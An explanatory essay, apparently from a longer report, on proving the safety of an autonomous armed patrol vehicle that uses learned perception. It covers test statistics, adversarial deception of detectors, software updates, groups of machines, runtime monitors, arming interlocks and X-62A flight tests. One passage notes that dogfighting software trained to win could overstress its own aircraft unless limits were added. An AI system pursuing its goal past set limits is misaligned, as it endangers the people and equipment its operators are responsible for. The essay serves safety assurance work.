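Confidence can also mislead when the images are like those in the test but the mix of vehicles is different. Suppose the detector recognises 99% of enemy trucks and mistakes 1% of friendly trucks for enemy ones. In a balanced test with 1,000 of each, 990 of its 1,000 "enemy" labels would be right. But at the gate, 10,000 friendly trucks might pass for every ten enemy ones. The detector would then produce about 100 false "enemy" labels and ten true ones, so the label would be right only 9% of the time. Balanced data are good for training, but the safety case has to show how often the label would be right in the traffic the base actually gets.

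### Enemies who deceive the detector

Unlike fog, an enemy may deliberately interfere with perception by hiding vehicles, setting out decoys or jamming sensors, and will keep using whatever works. A 2022 article in Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine, describes machine learning as "distinctly vulnerable to deception and perturbation".

A safety case can't use the failure rate from ordinary trials to estimate the failure rate against a competent opponent, because the opponent may deceive the system deliberately. Suppose a detector fails for one in every 1,000 appearances that a truck could have. If the truck's appearance is random, the detector will fail once in 1,000 encounters on average. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make the detector fail every time, on every patrol vehicle with the same software.

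Some deceptions, such as hiding a truck from the robot, are mainly a military problem. Others are a safety problem because they could make the robot fire at something harmless. An enemy might try to cause this, since a robot that kills civilians does great damage to the army that owns it. Jamming can create both problems, for example by cutting off the signals that identify friendly vehicles. If those signals are lost, the patrol vehicle should hold its fire.

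AMLAS offers little help against an enemy who tries to fool the detector. The 2021 guidance mentions "adversarial behaviours" as one possible source of bad inputs, and developers are supposed to record such inputs and plan a response. The Pentagon's requirement to test weapons against realistic countermeasures goes further, but testers can try only the tricks they think of. Human sentries can be tricked too, but a trick that fools one may not fool another. It is safer to assume that an enemy will sometimes fool the detector and to argue that the rest of the vehicle will then prevent a wrongful shot.

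### Why a battlefield is harder to describe than a road

Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how to show that a description of a driverless car's operating domain is complete. The problem is worse for a weapon, because armies often paint their vehicles to make them hard to see, whereas the stop sign that Paterson and colleagues use as an example has a standard shape and colour so that people will notice it.

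An army often doesn't know where its next war will be and can't easily collect pictures of the other side's equipment, whereas a self-driving car company can choose its city, film the streets for years and suspend the service when it snows. According to the Defense One article, it is much easier to photograph pedestrians from many angles than Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles. The pictures also go out of date as both sides add armour, cover their vehicles with nets or bring in new models. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, warned that training data for military AI could be "faulty, old, or meaningless". In their analysis of AI aids for defending ships, they traced a possible attack on non-hostile targets back to training data.

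Military labels are also harder to define than civilian ones. A stop sign means the same thing to everyone, but whether a vehicle is "hostile" depends on who is driving it and what they intend. Both armies in the war in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so a detector could correctly identify a T-72 and still assign it to the wrong side. A surrendering soldier may be sitting in the truck he attacked from an hour earlier. Adding more photographs to the training data cannot resolve such cases.

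### The case for narrow domains and targets

The best reply is that a developer can limit a weapon to a small, well-known place and to targets that few harmless things resemble. For example, the Phalanx gun picks out incoming missiles largely by their speed and course, and few harmless objects fly at a ship that fast. The Harpy drone searches for enemy radar signals, which are also fairly distinctive. In both cases, the designers can describe the target by its motion or its signals instead of its appearance.

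Decoys can fool even these weapons. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. A narrow description of the target also leaves out what is next to it. A radar that the Harpy correctly identifies could be standing beside a hospital. Because these weapons rely mainly on measurements and rules that engineers can state, their record is little evidence of whether a network trained on photographs can be trusted to control a gun.

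Still, the same approach would make the patrol vehicle's case much stronger. The team could film the actual zone through the vehicle's own cameras for a year, which would close much of the gap that Eker and colleagues measured. It could also stop using the detector to determine hostility. The base could require every driver to stop at a barrier, and the vehicle could treat something as a possible target only if it is heavier than a car, has broken through the barrier and has kept going. A pressure plate and a radar can measure most of that without learned software. The detector would then have the simpler job of blocking a shot when it detects a person or an ambulance.

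This version is less useful because it can't stop an enemy who climbs the fence on foot or parks outside and fires over it. It can also make mistakes. An ambulance driver with a dying patient might crash through the barrier on a foggy night, when the detector is least likely to notice the red cross. But the team can state that risk, test for it and ask an official whether to accept it. The claim would hold only for that base, so moving the system to another base would require collecting new images and testing the detector again.

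## What testing can show about rare failures, updates and groups of machines

After narrowing the patrol vehicle's operating domain to one gate, the team still has to show how rarely the vehicle will fire on the wrong thing there. The team can't test every situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Testers therefore test a sample of situations and use statistics to estimate how the vehicle will behave in the rest.

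### How many clean trials a claim needs

Each time something approaches the gate, the patrol vehicle decides whether to fire. Suppose the team claims that fewer than one in 10,000 of these decisions leads to an unintended engagement. If the chance of an unintended engagement is p for each decision, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − p, and the chance of n decisions in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

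Engineers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means a vehicle exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The team therefore needs enough trials, n, to make (1 − p)ⁿ no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a limit of one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

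A test that allows one failure has to be longer, because a bad vehicle can pass with either no failures or exactly one. The combined chance of these results, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, must not exceed 0.05, which takes about 47,000 trials.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 50 hours |
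| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 57 years without a break |

The team should choose its test before it starts. If it plans 30,000 trials and extends the test to 47,000 only after seeing a failure, a vehicle exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The shorter test can also reject good vehicles. One that makes a mistake once in 100,000 decisions, ten times better than the claim, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

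Some well-known test campaigns have been far smaller. In 2022 and 2023, the US research agency DARPA flew AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, on 21 test flights. By the same formula, 21 clean flights would support only the claim that fewer than about 13% of flights go wrong. DARPA wasn't trying to measure a failure rate, and each flight involved many decisions. However, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, so the later flights tested different software from the earlier ones.

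One mistake in 10,000 decisions isn't a strict limit for a weapon. A base with ten patrol vehicles, each making 50 decisions a day, would reach 10,000 decisions in 20 days, so it could expect an unintended engagement about every three weeks. Reducing that to one roughly every five years would require a limit of about one in a million, and the team would need three million trials without a mistake to show that the system met it.

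### What counts as a trial

The formula works only if the trials are independent, and successive video frames rarely are. A ten-second recording of an ambulance at the gate might contain 250 frames, but it counts as one trial. A supplier who reports "30,000 test images" may have far fewer independent trials.

The trials also have to contain the same mix of traffic and weather as real use. That makes the overall figure accurate, but like average accuracy, this figure can hide mistakes on rare objects. If one vehicle in 200 at the gate is an ambulance, 30,000 trials include about 150 ambulances. Even if the patrol vehicle shoots none of them, the team can claim only that it shoots fewer than one ambulance in 50. A vehicle that shot one ambulance in 50 and made no other mistakes would be exactly at the one-in-10,000 limit, so the separate limit for ambulances needs its own trials.

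### The results of 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that flight software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail about once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

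Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging could shorten the testing time. Engineers can plot how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve to predict later rates. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

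Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the program runs for t hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The same rule applies to decisions, so after 30,000 trials without a failure, the base with ten patrol vehicles would face a 50% chance of an unintended engagement in its next 30,000 decisions, or about two months of operation.

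In their data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Debugging gets slower because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones can be extremely rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

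Neither paper shows that the software is unreliable. A program could meet the aviation requirement, but nobody could establish that by testing it. The patrol vehicle's limit of one in 10,000 is much less strict, and a determined team could test for it. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. They had to add separate protection if they needed greater reliability.

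In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) defended failure probabilities for software against engineers who consider them a waste of effort. They argued that people who disagree about the best way to certify software still have to argue about which way leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, because that depends on the system and the evidence available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

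### Using earlier evidence

A team usually starts with some relevant knowledge. Bayesian statistics let it combine earlier evidence with new trials, and Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence counts as a number of clean trials already completed. If a team needs 30,000 clean trials and the record of a nearly identical patrol vehicle at another base is worth 20,000, it needs only 10,000 more.

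It is hard to show that the record is equivalent to 20,000 trials rather than 200. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and no way to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. A developer's good reputation adds little confidence. If all eight of its previous products met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the ninth will not.

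Expert opinion can also count as earlier evidence, but even small doubts can greatly weaken the claim it supports. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to turn an expert's partial confidence into a cautious claim. If an expert is 99% sure that the patrol vehicle makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 decisions but knows nothing about the other 1% of possibilities, the most cautious assumption is that the vehicle gets every decision wrong in those cases. The chance of a mistake on the next decision is then just over 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit. Even a short test would rule out a vehicle that bad, so a few hundred trials are useful although they can't support the full claim.

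A Bayesian argument assumes that future conditions will resemble those that produced the evidence. If an enemy watches the vehicle for a year and finds a way to fool it, 20,000 old trials can suddenly become almost useless as evidence.

### Simulated trials

Computers can now run far more trials than any test range. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine an autonomous system's decisions over trillions of scenarios. At such speeds, 30,000 trials are easy to run. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but wrote that it was still doubtful whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging whether each result was correct.

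The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and advises testers to compare both the average and the spread of a simulator's predictions with results from physical tests. This works well for stopping distances, because a few dozen runs down a wet slope would show whether the simulator is badly wrong.

Rare recognition mistakes are much harder to check. Suppose the simulator leaves out the glare from wet paint, which causes one real mistake in 1,000 encounters. A team that compared the simulator with 300 live trials would probably not see that mistake. The simulated vehicle could then pass 30 million trials without making it. To show by direct comparison that the simulator misses fewer than one real mistake per 10,000 encounters, the team would need to run about 30,000 of the live trials it was trying to avoid.

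Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Engineers can search millions of simulated encounters for near misses and then stage the worst ones on a test range. They will still miss a new enemy tactic unless someone has put it in the simulator.

### Widening the permitted use step by step

The team can also collect more trials once the system is in service. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, expect ships to switch between remote control and autonomy for some years, and recommend gradually expanding the conditions in which they may operate. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report similar advice from a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants advised developers to combine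 simulation with physical tests, and to start in restricted settings before deploying a robot more widely.

The patrol vehicles could start with their guns disarmed and record each time they would have fired. Ten of them would log 30,000 decisions in 60 days. If the record was clean, the base could arm them in daylight at one gate, and later at night.

This may be the best evidence the team can get, because the pictures come from the real gate. But somebody has to check the recordings against what drove up, and two months might not include a single enemy truck. The approach also assumes that each step is similar enough to the previous one for the earlier results to apply. A clean record in daylight is weak evidence about performance at night. An enemy can also study the disarmed vehicles, find a weakness and wait to use it until the guns are live.

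### Comparing the machine with people

A comparison with human performance can justify a less demanding limit. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Likewise, if sentries wrongly open fire in one decision out of 1,000, about 3,000 trials without such an error would show that the patrol vehicle is probably no worse.

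The comparison requires a reliable figure for the sentries, and an army may not have one. Measuring it would take thousands of trials with people. Road safety has much better figures, but deaths are so rare per mile driven that the comparison takes a great deal of driving. American road traffic causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe.

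For the comparison to hold, the sentries and the machine must also face the same situations. They might in peacetime trials, but in a war the enemy will look for the situations that the machine handles worst. A machine that scored as well as the sentries in trials could then do much worse than them on real guard duty.

### Why approval does not last

Each of these methods produces evidence about one version of the software. When developers repair a fault, they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

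On a strict view, the count of clean trials therefore goes back to zero after every update. The ten patrol vehicles take two months to make the required 30,000 decisions. If the developers retrain the detector every month, they replace each version after 15,000 decisions, half the number required.

Armed forces still have good reasons to update quickly. US policy requires engineers to be able to reprogram AI weapons rapidly, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2024), expects the side that can fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably to have the advantage in future conflicts. Suppose an enemy starts painting its trucks in a pattern that makes the detector confuse them with the base's own, and the developers have a new version ready in three days. Waiting two months for evidence would leave the base with a fault that the enemy knows about, but installing the update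 at once may introduce new faults that have not yet been found.

Regression testing can preserve some of the old evidence by repeating earlier tests on the new version to check that it still passes them. With hand-written code, engineers can often see which functions a change affects and focus on those. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once, so testers have to repeat every test. Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce a different network each time.

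The team could run the new detector on recordings of the old one's 30,000 decisions, provided the developers hadn't used those recordings for training. If the two versions agreed every time, the team could claim that they differ in fewer than one decision in 10,000. The new version's mistake rate would then be no more than about two in 10,000, though with somewhat less confidence than before. This check is useful and takes little effort, but the old recordings don't contain the enemy's new paint. The team therefore can't use them to find out whether the update works on that paint or what else the network now does in response to it.

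The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It calls for the set of test images that developers never see to grow over time, so that it covers more of the conditions the system will meet. The manual also requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain each model, and requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding.

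Testers must support rolling back to an earlier version if the new one causes problems. After a rollback, the evidence gathered on the earlier version applies again, but the weakness that the enemy had found also returns. It may be better to keep the update and temporarily limit what the new version can do, for example by having a guard approve every shot until it has made enough decisions without error.

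Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) asks how anyone will know when a data set no longer matches the world, and whether an enemy could cause the loss of performance. Users may also change how they use a weapon. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could see for themselves whether the new tactic worked, but for an autonomous weapon, testers would have to find out.

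### Software that keeps learning

An adaptive system keeps learning during use, so even a perfect test shows only how it behaves at the time of the test. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its operators might hardly notice the change until a mission required it to cross brown ground.

Such a system may also lose its training for rare but important situations, because it keeps adjusting to what it sees most often. In the extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, it loses nearly everything it originally learned. A patrol vehicle that saw 50 friendly trucks a day and one ambulance a month could gradually get worse at recognising ambulances without anyone finding out until the next one arrived.

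Continual learning also undermines calculations based on clean trials. Ten identical vehicles can pool their decisions and reach 30,000 in two months. If each vehicle learns from its own gate, the vehicles become ten different systems, and each needs its own 30,000 trials. Collecting them would take 600 days, and by then the vehicle would have changed again.

Existing methods don't cover this case well. Barker and colleagues note that IEC 61508 and similar standards mainly suit systems that respond the same way every time and have fairly stable hazards. The Department of Defense's manual focuses on models trained from labelled examples and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

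Developers can choose to freeze a weapon's machine learning model so that it changes only when they release a new version. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), calls for testing that continues after fielding, but it is too sweeping when it writes that machine learning systems are "designed to be continuously evolving", which makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". With a frozen model, the vehicles can still send their recordings to the developers, who train a new version, test it and release it to all ten at once. This is slower than learning at the gate, and the guidebook warns that an enemy may be able to exploit a system that can't adapt. But it means the tests apply to the software that is controlling the gun.

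### When many machines act together

Tests of one machine reveal little about how a group will behave. In a crude description, the patrol vehicle is either parked, patrolling, tracking a target, turning back or stopped by a fault. Its weapon is armed or disarmed, and its radio link is working or not. That makes 20 states for one vehicle, 400 for two and about ten trillion for ten. A simulator that checked a million combinations a second would need four months for ten vehicles and 130 years for twelve. The real number is far larger, because this count leaves out the vehicles' positions, the weather and the order of events.

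Most of these combinations are harmless. The dangerous ones are those in which the vehicles influence each other. Suppose they share reports of targets, and each needs less evidence to fire once another has reported an enemy truck. One vehicle detects an ambulance, classifies it as a possible truck and reports it. A second vehicle also has inconclusive sensor data, but it counts the report as confirmation and reports a truck too. The first vehicle then counts the second report as confirmation and fires. Neither vehicle would have fired alone. Testers could run 30,000 trials with a single vehicle without seeing this mistake, because it would receive no reports from other vehicles.

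US testers have to look for this kind of unexpected joint behaviour, called emergent behaviour. It can appear even in very simple machines. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard had 1,024 coin-sized robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. Traffic jams and robots that wandered off course were much more common in the large group than in small ones, so the researchers had to program the robots to detect and correct such errors among their neighbours.

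A group of machines that check each other may be little safer than one machine if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a patrol vehicle may fire only if two out of three vehicles agree on the target, and each mistakes one ambulance in 100 for a truck. If their mistakes were independent, two or more would be wrong together about once in 3,400 ambulances. But three vehicles with the same software, operating in the same fog, might be wrong together almost once in 100.

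Separately written programs share mistakes too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it.

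Testing may not reveal that the programs' failures are connected. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failures. Engineers who concluded that the programs fail independently would overestimate the reliability of the whole system several hundredfold.

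The guidebook recommends mixing a few real machines with many simulated ones, which lets testers try large groups without the cost and danger of putting them all on a range. These tests can expose bad interactions, but they can't cover trillions of combinations. Designers can help by keeping the interactions simple, as Littlewood and Strigini advise for software in general. They could let a report from one patrol vehicle stop another from firing, but never make it more likely to fire. Reviewers could then rule out the chain of false confirmations by checking one short rule. However, an enemy who learned to fake the reports could stop all ten guns from firing.

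## Limiting the harm when the system fails

If a team can't show that learned software almost never fails, it can try to show that a failure would do little harm. A fuse, for example, protects a house from a faulty toaster whatever the fault is. In the patrol vehicle, a runtime monitor plays this role by overriding the main software before the vehicle crosses a limit.

### How a runtime monitor works

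In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this rescue and explains how the same design can supervise any controller that nobody can fully verify, including learned software.

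On the patrol vehicle, the learned driving software would be the main controller and would propose each movement. A backup controller would do nothing but brake. The monitor would predict where each proposed movement leads, and a switching rule would determine which controller's command reaches the wheels. The monitor, the backup and the rule can all be short hand-written programs, so engineers can check them far more thoroughly than the learned software.

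The rule has to take effect before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. A state, meaning the vehicle's position and speed, is therefore safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Call the set of safe states S. If x is the current state and f(x, u) is the state that follows command u, the rule is:

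- u = u_main, if f(x, u_main) is in S
- u = u_backup, otherwise

A vehicle that starts in S therefore stays in S, because either the monitor has checked that the next state is safe, or the backup takes over from a state where it can still keep the vehicle within its limits. This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it holds even if the learned software proposes the worst possible movement every time.

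This partly solves the problem of updates, because developers could retrain the driving software every month without verifying the monitor again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with a monitor, developers still need some confidence in the main controller. The monitor's guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle, and fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently from the model.

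Airworthiness officials expect developers to rely on the design of the whole aircraft in this way. The US Air Force Life Cycle Management Center told programmes in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) that learned software typically fails to meet some Air Force verification standards, and that they may need "specific architectures" to compensate. Britain's aviation regulator takes a similar position.

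### The patrol vehicle at its fence

Suppose the vehicle drives straight at the fence at speed v. The monitor and brakes take a time t to respond, the brakes then slow the vehicle at a rate a, and the position reading may be wrong by a distance e. The monitor must start braking while the measured distance to the fence is still at least:

vt + v²/2a + e

At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 5 metres during a 0.5-second delay. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres, so the vehicle needs 17.5 metres to stop. A possible position error of 5 metres raises the required distance to 22.5 metres.

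The result is only as good as the numbers behind it:

| Situation | Delay | Braking | Position error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s on dry ground | 5 m | 12.5 m | 5 m | 22.5 m |
| The learned software accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 5.3 m | 15.1 m | 5 m | 25.4 m |
| Wet grass halves the braking | 5 m | 25 m | 5 m | 35 m |
| 6 m/s on dry ground | 3 m | 4.5 m | 5 m | 12.5 m |

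If the team sets the monitor to 22.5 metres and the grass is wet, the vehicle could end up 7.5 metres beyond the fence line even with a perfect position reading. The safe choice is to assume the worst braking that the operating domain allows, but this reduces the area where the vehicle can drive at full speed in any direction. In a zone 100 metres square, that area is only 30% of the ground with a margin of 22.5 metres, and 9% with a margin of 35 metres.

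At 10 m/s, the vehicle also can't meet the requirement to halt within two seconds of a guard's stop command. It needs half a second to respond and 2.5 seconds to brake, three seconds in total. To meet the requirement with these brakes, it can't drive faster than 6 m/s.

When the vehicle loses its satellite position signal, the possible error in its estimated position grows every second. If the last reading put it 60 metres from the fence, it has 37.5 metres more than it needs. With no other information, the monitor must allow for the vehicle driving straight at the fence at 10 m/s, so it must brake the vehicle within 3.75 seconds. If wheel sensors and a gyroscope keep the error from growing by more than half a metre per second, a vehicle that stays 60 metres from the fence can continue for 75 seconds. It then has to stop and wait because its position is too uncertain for it to move safely.

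A fake signal is more dangerous than a lost one. If an enemy slowly shifts the reported position by 100 metres, the whole margin becomes useless, while the receiver still reports an error of 5 metres. Comparing the signal with the wheel sensors would catch a sudden jump but might miss a slow drift. A better check is a cable buried inside the fence, like the boundary wire of a robotic lawnmower. The vehicle would brake when it detected the cable, whatever position the receiver reported.

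A vehicle that stays inside the fence can still fire beyond it. A mechanical stop limits how far the gun can turn relative to the vehicle, but the safe arc turns with the vehicle, so the monitor needs the vehicle's heading as well. At a range of 500 metres, a two-degree error moves the point of impact by about 17 metres, and a ricochet can go in almost any direction.

### Arming, time limits and shut-off

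Engineers can contain some firing failures with even simpler devices. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety precepts for uncrewed systems recommend keeping power off the firing circuit until as late as possible. A weapon should need at least two separate messages, one to arm and one to fire, and should respond only if they arrive in that order. Each message should carry a particular weapon's identifier, so that a command meant for one vehicle can't fire another's gun. At least one message should come from outside the vehicle. On the patrol vehicle, this would be the guard's arming message, because the onboard software determines when to fire.

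An interlock like this is good protection against the gun firing in the garage, but it can't prevent a shot at the wrong target once the guard has armed the gun.

A timer can disarm the gun after, say, two hours unless the guard arms it again. The timer needs only a clock, which should be separate from the main computer. Arming the vehicle for two hours a day instead of 24 cuts the time in which a wrong shot is possible by eleven-twelfths. Loading less ammunition, such as 20 rounds, also limits the harm by capping the number of shots. Neither measure makes a first wrong shot less likely while the gun is armed.

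The shut-off has to work even if the main computer is sending commands nonstop. The stop signal should go directly to a switch that cuts the firing circuit and to brakes that engage when they lose power. Under the precepts, crews should also treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe. A software fault could make a control room screen wrongly show "disarmed", so the vehicle should also have a mechanical indicator that a mechanic can check before walking in front of the gun.

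### When the radio link fails

A guard can't send a stop command over a dead radio link, so the designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do without one. Every option creates a danger of its own:

| Behaviour when the link fails | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and disarm | No shots while nobody can intervene | A jammer can switch off the base's defences |
| Disarm and return to the garage | The enemy is less likely to capture the gun | The vehicle drives past people with nobody supervising it |
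| Disarm and keep patrolling | The vehicle can still record what happens | Soldiers may think it is protecting them |
| Keep fighting for a fixed time | Jamming doesn't open an immediate gap | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |

A time limit on the last option reduces the exposure, but less than it would if links failed at random. A vehicle that makes 50 firing decisions a day would make one in only about a sixth of randomly chosen five-minute periods. But an enemy will jam the radio just before attacking, when the vehicle is likely to have several decisions to make and soldiers may be running across the zone.

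The designers must also choose what happens when the link returns. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that return control as soon as the system is safe from "latched" monitors, which return it only after a set condition is met. Immediate return suits the fence, where the vehicle can brake, turn and drive on. A latch is better for the gun. If the link drops for three seconds behind a fuel tank, the gun should stay disarmed until the guard has looked at the scene and rearmed it.

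The most defensible default for the patrol vehicle is probably to disarm and stop, with sentries ready to take over. If the commander wants it to keep fighting, the safety case has to include that period as time without human supervision.

### The X-62A

The best-known military use of this approach is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning software has flown since December 2022. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the AI. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said every flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

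The first campaign consisted of 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some of the software flew against simulated opponents at close range and some beyond visual range. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited the safety trips with letting its team fly an AI agent, update it and fly it again within hours. This was practical because the monitor doesn't depend on the software it supervises.

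In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). The programme's manager told reporters that before the dogfights the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). Software trained to win may damage its own aircraft unless protecting it is part of the task. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, the manager said, so the developers had to add them before the live flights.

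The work has continued since then:

- In May 2024 the jet carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles per hour under AI control, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.
- In February 2026 The Aviationist (2026) reported a test of missile-evasion software, with pilots on board to disengage it.
- In April 2026 AI agents used a real infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.
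- In the same month, testers tried out improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how well the rules worked.
- In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a converted standard F-16, whose pilot can switch between human and AI control.

A separate experiment on the X-62A tested a more modern monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their system mixes the two commands gradually instead of switching between them:

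command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its safe region, and β sets how early the system steps in. Far from the edge, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control.

The system passed all 14 tests. But in the g-force test, where it capped the pilot's command, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Such overshoots can't occur in the simplified aircraft model used in the calculations. This one was harmless, but the same kind of error in the patrol vehicle's braking model could make it cross the fence. The flights also didn't test the system on learned software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural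 network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

Edwards Air Force Base described the dogfights as proof that aircraft can use AI safely. They are good evidence of that when 200 automatic limits and a trained pilot back up the AI. An uncrewed weapon has no pilot on board to take over, and the automatic limits protect the aircraft, not the people it might shoot at. The tests don't show that a monitor can stop an AI from choosing the wrong target. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

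### What mathematical proof can show about a network

Engineers would need a monitor less if they could prove that the network itself never does anything dangerous, but the most common proofs cover only small pixel changes to a single picture. To produce such a proof, software starts with the range of values each pixel could have, then calculates the range of every later value in the network, layer by layer (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

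These ranges tend to come out too wide. Suppose two inputs can each be anything from −1 to 1. One neuron adds them, another subtracts the second from the first, and a third adds the two results. The second input cancels out, so the total is twice the first input and must lie between −2 and 2. But software that tracks only ranges gives each of the first two neurons a range of −2 to 2, and so gives the total a range of −4 to 4. If the total has to stay below 3, the software can't prove that it does, even though it never exceeds 2.

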